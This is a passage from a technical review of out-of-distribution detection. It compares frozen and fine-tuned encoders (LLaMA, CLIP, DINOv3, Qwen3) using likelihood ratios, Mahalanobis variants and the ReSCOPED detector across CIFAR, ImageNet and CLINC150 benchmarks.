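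$$A = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i,z_j)\right|$$

On Banking, the cosine similarity was 0.9992 for RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2°) and 0.5529 for LLaMA-7B (about 56°). Liu and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's features are isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions, and that this is why cosine distance works so well on them.

"Isotropic" is too strong, since evenly spread vectors would have a value near 0. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) assumes the opposite, that transformer language models place ID inputs in a narrow cone. A narrow cone also need not make the cosine score ineffective, because AUROC depends on the order of the similarities, not their size. In the same experiments, frozen RoBERTa-large scored 99.8% with cosine when 20NewsGroups was the ID dataset.

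In both near-OOD splits, MD was slightly ahead of cosine on the frozen LLaMA 7B and 13B models, and cosine was slightly ahead on the 30B and 65B models. Cosine's clearest advantage is that it works with very few examples.

### As fine-tuning continues

As the 7B model learned the ID classes, nearly all the detection scores improved along with its accuracy. Some later declined, mainly MSP and energy on far-OOD texts. Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best ID validation result, so they did not need OOD examples to decide when to stop.

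This is better than the result for RoBERTa, which became worse at detecting new domains after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference to the training objective. On SST-2, they also tried the more usual method of replacing LLaMA's output layer with a classifier. That version overfitted more and detected OOD texts less well with every score, especially the distance scores. In a two-dimensional plot of the features after generative training, the ID texts formed a cluster for each class, but these clusters remained separate from the OOD texts.

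The explanation is plausible, but the comparison of objectives covers only one ID dataset and only far-OOD detection. LoRA may also have protected the pretrained features, and we can't rule this out without a comparison with full fine-tuning.

### The likelihood ratio

The GNOME score averages distances from a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, also use both versions of a model, but they compare the probabilities that the two versions give to a text. (This group is not the one behind *OpenOOD v1.5*.) A language model computes the probability of a text $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

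$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Let $\theta$ be the pretrained weights and $\theta'$ the weights after fine-tuning on ID texts. The anomaly score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

A high score means that fine-tuning on the ID data had little effect on the text's probability or lowered it. The fine-tuning uses next-token prediction, so neither the training nor the score needs class labels.

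If one knew the true distributions of OOD and ID texts, the ratio of a text's likelihoods under the two would be the best possible test, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The fine-tuned model approximates the ID distribution. Nobody knows the OOD distribution in advance, so Zhang and colleagues use the pretrained model as a stand-in, assuming that OOD inputs will at least be ordinary human language.

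A hypothetical example shows why one model is not enough. Suppose a long ID text has a log probability of −60 under the pretrained model and −40 under the fine-tuned one, while a short OOD text has −15 and −18. Both models assign the short text a higher probability because it has fewer tokens, so either model alone would rank the OOD text as more normal. The log ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability is −20 for the ID text and +3 for the OOD text, which correctly ranks the OOD text as less normal.

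The same thing happens with real texts. With long 20NewsGroups posts as ID data and short SST-2 reviews as OOD data, the likelihood from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning it ranked almost every pair of ID and OOD texts backwards. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 100%.

The near-OOD tests used three datasets of requests to an assistant. ROSTD and CLINC150 include designated OOD requests, while for SNIPS, two of the seven intents were held out as OOD. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B and for a detector by Podolskiy and colleagues that uses class labels and MD.

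| Dataset | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Label-based MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

(The notation suggests that "likelihood alone" comes from the pretrained model, but the surrounding argument fits the fine-tuned one better.)

The ratio beat the plain likelihood on all three datasets, and results for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B were similar. But on CLINC150, the detector that used labels beat the ratio by 6.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more informative there because CLINC150 has 150 ID classes, compared with five for SNIPS and 13 for ROSTD.

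Subtracting log probabilities resembles what RMD does with distances and has a similar drawback. If a text is improbable under both models, much of the evidence that it is OOD cancels. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which violate the assumption that OOD inputs are ordinary language. On one collection of these messages, Llama 2 7B detected spam with an AUROC of 96.0% using the likelihood alone, but only 86.6% using the ratio. The ratio also did badly on some short questions. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, its AUROC was 21.4% when the OOD inputs were general reading-comprehension questions. Computing the ratio for the model's answer to each question, given the question, raised the AUROC to 73.9%.

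### Tests on newer language models

Few studies test the same newer language model before and after fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues studied frozen features from Qwen3 on CLINC150. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared two different models on the same dataset. Claude Haiku, prompted without training examples, caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%. This comparison is useful for choosing between the two systems, but it reveals little about the effect of fine-tuning, and the catch rates mean little without the matching false-alarm rates.

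*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) comes closer to a paired test. It compares the likelihood ratio with a detector that leaves the model unchanged, using the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model from 2024. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a feature vector as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Without needing class labels, it records from ID texts which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and gives a high anomaly score to texts with unusual transitions.

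| AUROC by ID dataset | 2B, unchanged model | 2B, likelihood ratio | 9B, unchanged model | 9B, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (average of four splits) | 92% | 77% | 85% | 75% |
| ROSTD | 95.3% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| SNIPS | 97.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CLINC150 | 73.9% | 86.6% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

The unchanged model was clearly better on AGNews, where each split treats one news topic as in-distribution. The ratio was better on the other three datasets, although its advantage on CLINC150 shrank from 12.7 points at 2B to 1.3 at 9B. Shaheen and Mendelson think that CLINC150's intents are too fine-grained for the autoencoder's features to separate, and that the larger model partly overcomes this. However, the unchanged 9B model did worse than the 2B model on the three datasets other than CLINC150.

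Because the results with and without fine-tuning use different scores, the table can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. The choice of score clearly affects results on the unchanged model. When Shaheen and Mendelson applied a variant of their detector to Gemma's raw activations instead of the autoencoder features, its average AUROC on AGNews fell from 91.2% to 75.3%, slightly below the 2B likelihood ratio.

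## Linear probes on frozen CLIP encoders

Linear probes can separate the benefit of class labels from the benefit of changing the encoder. The experiments above either lack a probe trained only on ID data or, as with RoBERTa, include one that is hard to interpret. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou and colleagues trained probes on a range of frozen image encoders. They also tried a variant that needs only class names and unlabelled ID images. Their best frozen detector scored 97.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, about one point higher than the fine-tuned Vision Transformer of 2021.

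### CLIP's two encoders

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Training pulls the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If $z_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $t_i$ the vector for its caption, the loss for that image is

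$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(z_i,t_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\cos(z_i,t_j)\big)}$$

where $j$ runs over all the captions in the batch and $s$ is a learned constant. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images. Captions often name the things in a picture, so the training data contain a great deal of information about classes even though nobody sorted the images into a fixed list.

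CLIP can classify an image without further training by encoding a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picking the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. Adaloglou and colleagues average the vectors of six phrases per class. They then apply a softmax to the similarities and take the largest probability. This version of MSP, which they call pseudo-MSP, requires class names but no ID images.

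Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, note that CLIP often has limited accuracy on a specific dataset without further training. A linear probe can improve that accuracy with little computation. The image vectors need computing only once, and training a probe on ImageNet took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Pseudo-label probing (PLP) trains the same linear layer without human labels. It first assigns each ID training image the class whose name is most similar to it:

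$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_c \cos(z_i, t_c)$$

PLP then trains the layer on these guesses as if they were correct. It falls between the label-free and labelled detectors in this report because it still requires knowing the ID classes and having names for them that CLIP's text encoder handles well.

### A 24-point range from the same features

The largest encoder in the study was CLIP ViT-G/14, which has over a billion parameters and was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. The table gives the AUROC of several scores on three near-OOD tests, with the same encoder in every row.

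| Score | Information about ID classes | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD to k-means clusters | None | 72.8% | 89.5% | 80.7% |
| kNN with $k=1$ | None | 87.6% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Pseudo-MSP | Names | 94.2% | 97.3% | 83.4% |
| PLP, energy | Names | 95.0% | 98.5% | 88.7% |
| PLP, RMD | Names | 97.1% | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| MD | Labels | 73.1% | 91.1% | 81.5% |
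| RMD | Labels | 96.3% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Linear probe, MSP | Labels | 94.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear probe, energy | Labels | 96.3% | 99.1% | 90.4% |
| Linear probe, RMD | Labels | 97.3% | 98.8% | 89.5% |

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC ranges from about 73% to 97.3%, and nearly all of that range comes from the distance formula. Switching from Mahalanobis distance (MD) to relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) raised AUROC by 23.2 points with the same features and labels. Labels explain little of MD's poor result, since replacing k-means clusters, which are based on image features alone, with the true classes raised its AUROC by only 0.3 points.

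This is probably because uninformative directions obscure the useful ones in MD, as Ren and colleagues found for other networks. Suppose an OOD image deviates by 6 along a useful direction with a standard deviation of 2, and the encoder has 1,000 other directions with a standard deviation of 0.05. MD divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so the useful direction adds 9 to the image's MD. The other directions add about 1,000 to every image's MD, and this amount varies by about 45 between images, which is enough to hide the 9. Without the division by variance, the useful direction would add 36 to the squared distance and the others together only about 2.5.

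This may be why kNN did so much better than MD even though it uses no labels. kNN does not rescale the directions, so those with little variation hardly affect it. RMD cancels most of what those directions contribute. Adaloglou and colleagues did not measure how much individual directions contribute in CLIP, so this explanation is an inference from the pattern of results.

A probe removes uninformative directions differently, by reducing each feature vector to one logit per class (100 for CIFAR-100) and discarding whatever does not affect the logits. The probe's RMD must be computed on these logits, because the probe does not change the features and so would not change their RMD. The probe added little because RMD already corrects for the uninformative directions. Compared with RMD on the original features, RMD on the logits gained one point on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 0.2 points on NINCO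 and nothing on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### Class names in place of labels

Using human labels instead of pseudo-labels improved detection with RMD by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The gain was somewhat larger on NINCO, at 1.1 points with RMD and 1.7 with energy. For a large CLIP model and everyday classes, the class names apparently provide most of the benefit of human labels.

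The gap between using no class information and using class names looks much larger, at 9.5 points between kNN and PLP with RMD. Some of that gap may come from the change in score, however, because RMD improved so much on MD with true labels. The study has no result for RMD with k-means clusters, which would show how RMD performs without class information.

Pseudo-MSP's 94.2% is also far above the 69.49% that Fort and colleagues obtained from an earlier CLIP model using only the CIFAR-100 class names. The phrases and scores differ, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap. Still, *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) reports only 73.99% for the much smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, using class names alone and MSP.

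PLP does not always beat pseudo-MSP. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, PLP with MSP scored 92.7%, below pseudo-MSP. With ImageNet as the ID data, PLP with energy beat pseudo-MSP on NINCO for all four sizes of CLIP, by an average of 3.9 points, but the smallest model did worse with PLP on SUN, a collection of scenes (88.69% versus 91.93%). Better classification is unlikely to explain the gains, since PLP raised ViT-G's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.5% and lowered the accuracy of the two smallest models on average.

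### Comparison with the fine-tuned models of 2021

The frozen encoder's 97.3% exceeds the 96.23% that Fort and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned R50+ViT-B_16 with MD. This establishes that a detector can reach that level without any change to its encoder. The larger fine-tuned ViT-L/16 did slightly better than either. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, lists its results with three scores, which allows a closer comparison on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10:

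| Score | ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-G/14, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 94.1% (probe) |
| RMD | 97.11% | 97.3% (probe), 96.3% (features) |
| MD | 97.98% | 73.1% (features) |

The fine-tuned model and the frozen encoder with a probe are within 0.2 points of each other under MSP and RMD, and differ widely only under MD.

Fine-tuning might still help CLIP ViT-G. Adaloglou and colleagues did not fine-tune it on CIFAR-100, and it is larger than the 2021 models and was pretrained on different data.

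The results also do not extend to frozen CLIP encoders of every size. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP ViT-B/16, its AUROC with MSP on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 79.90%, about 14 points below the same kind of probe on ViT-G. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, scored 83.16%. The ResNet-18 also led narrowly on NINCO, 77.66% to 76.92%, but the probe led on the far-OOD test against SVHN, 93.30% to 81.25%. A frozen CLIP encoder can therefore score lower than an ordinary fine-tuned network on near-OOD inputs, although the comparison does not measure the effect of fine-tuning CLIP because the architectures and pretraining differ.

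Adaloglou and colleagues compared small encoders (ViT-B/16) with different pretraining, using kNN with $k=1$, and the best one depended on the pair of ID and OOD datasets. At this size, CLIP gained little from the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, probably because the network was too small to use them.

### Probing and fine-tuning the same encoder

For ImageNet, Adaloglou and colleagues compared frozen CLIP encoders with public versions that others had fine-tuned on it. They scored the probes with energy and the fine-tuned models with MSP. The last two columns show the AUROC averaged over five OOD collections: plants from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes (SUN and Places), textures and NINCO.

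| CLIP encoder | NINCO AUROC, probe | NINCO AUROC, tuned | NINCO FPR95, probe | NINCO FPR95, tuned | Average AUROC, probe | Average AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 79.23% | 80.94% | 78.31% | 63.70% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| ViT-L | 86.32% | 84.27% | 67.05% | 56.79% | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| ViT-H | 89.79% | 83.90% | 55.39% | 55.48% | 93.4% | 86.1% |

The paper highlights the average for ViT-H, which favours probing by 7.3 points, but the near-OOD results are less one-sided. On NINCO, fine-tuning won on AUROC for ViT-B, and probing won for ViT-L and ViT-H. On FPR95, the fine-tuned ViT-L was better by ten points, and the two versions of ViT-H were practically tied. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, there was therefore no reason to prefer the probe for any of the three models.

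The averages also include Places, which Adaloglou and colleagues excluded from another comparison because 59.5% of it overlaps with ImageNet's classes. Removing both scene collections lowers ViT-H's average advantage slightly, to 6.8 points.

The difference in detection scores is a more serious problem. For the ViT-G probe, switching from MSP to energy improved results by 1.3 points on NINCO and 4.8 on ImageNet-O, another set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. The comparison keeps the type and size of encoder the same, but some of the probe's apparent advantage could come from using the better score.

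A second experiment, with encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k, avoids this problem for ImageNet. The linear probe and the fine-tuned model both used energy there, so the NINCO columns below compare them on the same score. In the CIFAR columns, the probes used energy and the fine-tuned models used MD. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network than the ResNets.

| Encoder | NINCO, probe | NINCO, tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, tuned |
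|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| ViT-L | 95.2% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B | 95.9% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning made every encoder 3.0 to 6.6 points worse on NINCO. The ordering was the same on ImageNet-O. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing the encoder can harm near-OOD detection on images when the labels and the score stay the same. However, ImageNet-21k already includes labeled examples of most ImageNet classes, so these encoders had less to learn from fine-tuning than an encoder facing new classes would.

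The CIFAR results depend on the encoder. Fine-tuning improved both transformers, by seven and eight points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while ConvNeXt did slightly better with a probe, whichever dataset was in-distribution. Adaloglou and colleagues conclude that, after ImageNet-21k pretraining, fine-tuning is still the best approach for these small-scale tests, but their ConvNeXt results are an exception.

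The size of the transformers' gain is uncertain because the score also changed. Fort and colleagues reported 92.08% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-B combination with MSP, 2.9 points above the probe's 89.2% with energy. The gap is seven points when the combination uses MD instead.

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark with tests in which the ID and OOD images come from the same dataset. They report large gains from pretrained models without fine-tuning, but also that fine-tuning on the ID data is still the best choice in some situations.

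### Deliberately altered images

The results above all come from images that were not altered to deceive the detector. Adaloglou and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-G on CIFAR-10 images with small changes designed to make their features resemble those of a CIFAR-100 image. The AUROC of kNN fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, and that of pseudo-MSP from 94.2% to 49.5%, so both detectors did no better than chance. With smoother changes that looked more natural, kNN scored 55.8% and pseudo-MSP 51.9%.

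The alterations target the features rather than any particular score, so Adaloglou and colleagues expect them to defeat other detectors that use the same encoder. They showed this for only two scores, but the expectation is reasonable because a score computed from features cannot separate two images whose features are nearly identical. Replacing kNN with RMD would therefore be a poor defence, however much it helps with ordinary images.

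Fine-tuning does not remove the weakness. Fort altered CIFAR-10 images to mislead the fine-tuned ViT-L/16, and its AUROC with MD fell from 97.98% to 41.33%. At that level, the detector usually rated the altered images as more normal than real CIFAR-100 images. RMD did better, at 71.84%, and combining several detectors also helped. The alterations targeted the score directly, so these figures are not comparable with those for CLIP.

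For security, the practical difference between the two approaches is who has access to the encoder. Anyone can download a public CLIP model and study a detector built on it, whereas an organisation can keep a fine-tuned copy private. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since images altered to fool one encoder may also fool another, and Adaloglou and colleagues left that question to later work. A high AUROC on unaltered images is not evidence that either kind of detector can resist deliberate evasion.

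## Label-free detection with frozen DINOv3 and Qwen3

The frozen CLIP encoder that matched the fine-tuned Vision Transformers of 2021 used class names or labels, but Barkley and colleagues use neither. Their main encoders are DINOv3, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels, and Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba. They test 59 combinations of an encoder and a dataset pair, 51 with images and eight with text.

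### The two detectors

The simpler detector fits a single Gaussian to all ID features. Ren and colleagues had scored only 52.88% with this method on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, responds to local structure in the features. It adapts a method that Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, had applied directly to images and to robot-control data. ReSCOPED first trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the ID feature vectors. Training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each vector and teaches the network $D$ to recover the original. The network has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics processor. Its output gives an estimate of a gradient:

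$$s(z) = \frac{D(z,\sigma)-z}{\sigma^2} \approx \nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z)$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noised ID features. The vector $s$ points towards regions where ID features are denser. The diffusion literature calls it the score, but it is not a detection score.

For a new input, ReSCOPED divides the squared length of this vector by the local curvature:

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big)$$

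The curvature $\kappa$ measures how sharply the log density bends downwards around $z$, summed over all directions. Averaged over ID inputs, the top and bottom of the ratio are equal. This follows from integration by parts, provided the density falls to zero far from the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2 = \int \nabla p\cdot\nabla\log p\;dz = -\int p\,\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\log p\big)\,dz = \mathbb{E}_p[\kappa]$$

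With many features, both quantities often vary little relative to their size, so $T$ is close to 1 for most ID inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $s(z)=-z$, $\kappa=1{,}000$ and $T=\lVert z\rVert^2/1{,}000$, which lies between 0.91 and 1.09 for about 95% of ID inputs. An input whose features are all 0 has the highest density, and MD would score it as the most normal input possible. But its $T$ is 0, and ID inputs almost never come near it.

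Real features are not Gaussian, so their ratios may cluster around some other value. ReSCOPED therefore computes $T$ for each ID training example and fits a smooth density $h$ by placing a small bell curve on each value. The anomaly score is $-\log h(T(z))$, which is high when the ratio is unusually large or small.

Computing the curvature exactly would be slow. The largest Qwen3 model in the study produces 2,560 features, so the matrix $\nabla_z s$ has over 6.5 million entries. ReSCOPED instead draws a random vector $v$ whose independent entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and computes $v^\top(\nabla_z s)\,v$, which averages to the trace over many draws. A single draw is often accurate enough, and it takes about as much computation as one more pass through the small network.

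The remaining choice is the noise level. Too little noise leaves the detector sensitive to irrelevant detail, and too much erases the differences it needs. Barkley and colleagues tried a range of levels on all 59 combinations and found a broad middle region where detection worked best, so the exact value matters little. They needed OOD data to find this region, whereas they had chosen the noise levels for SCOPED from ID data alone.

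The same ratio works far better on features than on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, SCOPED scored 47.7% on images, slightly worse than chance, while ReSCOPED scored 96.9% on features from the large DINOv3 model. SCOPED also combines two noise levels, and its diffusion model may have learned from data other than the ID set, but these differences are unlikely to account for the 49-point gap.

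### Results on CIFAR

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the large DINOv3 model. Barkley and colleagues say this closely matches the two fine-tuned Vision Transformers of Fort and colleagues, which scored 95.53% and 96.23%. The frozen model ranked 5.7% of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.5% and 3.8% for the fine-tuned models.

That is a small deficit for a detector with no class information. The largest frozen CLIP encoder scored only 87.6% on this test without class names or labels. But ReSCOPED achieved the 94.3%, and Barkley and colleagues list no single-Gaussian result with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The single-Gaussian detector's strong CIFAR results are from the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

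The table gives AUROC for that direction, along with the single Gaussian's result against SVHN house numbers. S, B and L stand for small, base and large.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, single Gaussian | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with labels | 86.9% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 89.5% | 81.9% | 76.1% |
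| DINOv2 ViT-B | 95.2% | 89.4% | 82.9% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 86.4% | 86.4% | 99.7% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 92.3% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 97.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

Within DINOv3, going from the small to the large model raised the near-OOD score by 10.6 points but slightly lowered the score for detecting house numbers (SVHN), from 99.7% to 98.3%. Newer encoders were not always better. With the single Gaussian, DINOv2 beat the DINOv3 model of the same size by 2.9 points on CIFAR-100 and lost to it by 16 points on SVHN. DINOv3 has better overall averages in Barkley and colleagues' results, but these cover nine dataset pairs, most of which are far-OOD tests with scores near 100%. Among base-sized models, DINOv2 is the better choice if only near-OOD inputs matter, at least on this pair.

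### Better encoders and fine-tuning

These results show that a detector can come close to the 2021 figures without changing its encoder. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv3 and compared it only with older fine-tuned models, so their comparison does not measure what fine-tuning would add to it.

A better frozen encoder appears to make up for much of the lack of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the frozen ViT-B/16 scored 86.9% with the single Gaussian, and Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B_16 scored 98.42% with class-conditional MD. The frozen DINOv3 ViT-L scored 97.0%, which closes 88% of that gap. This comparison is rough because the two ViT-B models may not have started from the same checkpoint, and the fine-tuned one also had labels. Even so, the pattern resembles the one for LLaMA, where a larger frozen model made up most of the gap to a smaller fine-tuned one.

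The two papers almost allow a direct comparison between frozen and fine-tuned versions of the original DINO model. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO ViT-B_16 on CIFAR-100 and scored 88.78% against CIFAR-10. In Barkley and colleagues' table, the frozen DINOv1 ViT-B scores 89.5%, but with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Swapping the datasets changed the result for the ordinary fine-tuned ViT-B_16 by almost three points, so the similar DINO scores don't show whether fine-tuning helped.

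### Why the detectors converge

Barkley and colleagues also claim that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. The DINOv3 results on CIFAR can't support this, because the two detectors were already tied on the smallest model. The tests on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, provide better evidence. They use SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD datasets.

| Frozen encoder | SSB-hard, single Gaussian | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, single Gaussian | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
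|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Averaged over the two collections, the single Gaussian led by 9.3 points on the small model, trailed by 3.7 on the base model and led by 0.5 on the large one. The scores are well below 100%, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the gap narrowed. But there is only one model of each size and the lead switched twice, so a larger model might separate the detectors again.

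Barkley and colleagues attribute the agreement to stronger encoders, which they say make the relevant differences detectable by both kinds of detector. To support this, they plot the anomaly scores for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With larger DINOv3 models, the single Gaussian's distances for ID images spread out, but the distances for OOD images increased and the two groups overlapped less. ReSCOPED's scores also became more sharply separated. They conclude that the features are not simply becoming more Gaussian, which would have been the simplest explanation.

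A hypothetical example helps show what the agreement implies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 independent features take values near either −3 or +3, with variance 1 around each, and the other 980 are standard Gaussians. An OOD input has the value 0 in all 20 and is otherwise ordinary. Its distance under the single Gaussian is about 980, compared with 1,000 for a typical ID input, so that detector rates it as slightly more normal. ReSCOPED catches it. Between two clusters the log density bends upwards, which lowers $\kappa$ and raises $T$ to about 1.2, far outside the usual range. (With only one such feature, $T$ would be about 1.01 and ReSCOPED would miss the input too.)

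If many near-OOD images sat between known clusters like this, ReSCOPED should have a clear advantage. On the large DINOv3 model it has none, which suggests that most unfamiliar images there lie outside the whole cloud of ID features rather than in gaps within it. Barkley and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits the outward movement in their plots.

With a large encoder, the single Gaussian is the obvious detector to try first, because it performed about as well without needing a second network.

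### Qwen3 and BERT on text

Barkley and colleagues ran two tests with text. One is the near-OOD test on CLINC150. The other uses SST film reviews as ID data and takes OOD texts from newsgroups, image captions and two collections of sentence pairs. These OOD texts come from different sources than the reviews, so the second test is mainly a test of detecting new domains.

The baselines come from Keyang Xu and colleagues' *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. Their detector fits one Gaussian to the features at each of an encoder's 12 layers, which gives 12 distances $M_\ell(x)$ per text. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data, then combines them into a weighted sum:

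$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

Xu and colleagues also adapted the encoders to the ID texts in two ways. One continues the training to predict hidden words. The other trains the encoder to distinguish ID texts from sentences taken from Wikipedia and books. Both change the encoder's weights, but neither uses sentiment or intent labels. (Barkley and colleagues describe the distances as class-conditional at one point, but Xu and colleagues discarded the class labels.)

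| Encoder and detector | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT frozen, 12-layer distances | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT adapted both ways, 12-layer distances | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa frozen, 12-layer distances | 78.6% | 99.8% |
| RoBERTa adapted both ways, 12-layer distances | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| BERT frozen, single Gaussian | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| BERT frozen, ReSCOPED | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B frozen, single Gaussian | 85.6% | 93.9% |
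| Qwen3-0.6B frozen, ReSCOPED | 85.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B frozen, single Gaussian | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B frozen, ReSCOPED | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B frozen, single Gaussian | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-4B frozen, ReSCOPED | 90.0% | 94.9% |

On CLINC150, frozen Qwen3-4B beat the best adapted BERT by 8.2 points. Barkley and colleagues leave out the RoBERTa results, the best of which Qwen3-4B beat by 5.9 points. The choice of encoder seems to matter more than adaptation. Replacing BERT with Qwen3-4B raised the single Gaussian's AUROC by 11.2 points, about twice what adaptation added to either older model.

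On SST, Qwen3-4B scored three points below the adapted BERT, but frozen RoBERTa scored 99.8%, higher than both, so fine-tuning was not necessary. RoBERTa is much smaller and older than Qwen3-4B, so size and age are poor guides to how well a frozen encoder detects a new domain.

Barkley and colleagues averaged Qwen3's token vectors into a single feature vector per text, which may have lost some information. For RoBERTa, no single layer gave more than 89.8% on SST with a one-class support vector machine, while Euclidean distances from all 12 layers gave 99.5%. Combining layers might also help Qwen3, but this is far from certain, because BERT did better on SST with one averaged vector and a single Gaussian than with all 12 layers.

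The two detectors converged most clearly on SST, where the single Gaussian led ReSCOPED by 17.5 points with the smallest Qwen3 model, 5.8 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. On CLINC150, they were never more than 0.6 points apart with Qwen3.

Both detectors could screen requests before a language model answers them. The model has to process a request before it replies, and the detector can reuse the features from that step. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds for Qwen3-4B on one graphics processor. Barkley and colleagues also scored requests word by word, and warn that the first few words give unstable scores. They illustrate this procedure with one known and one unknown request, which is too few to measure how often an early decision would be wrong.

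### CLINC150 results across papers

Barkley and colleagues write that their label-free detectors rival or outperform "methods using fine-tuning and class labels". But none of their text baselines used class labels, and other papers report much higher results on CLINC150 for encoders fine-tuned with labels. Ren and colleagues got 97.92% with BERT, 7.6 points above Qwen3-4B.

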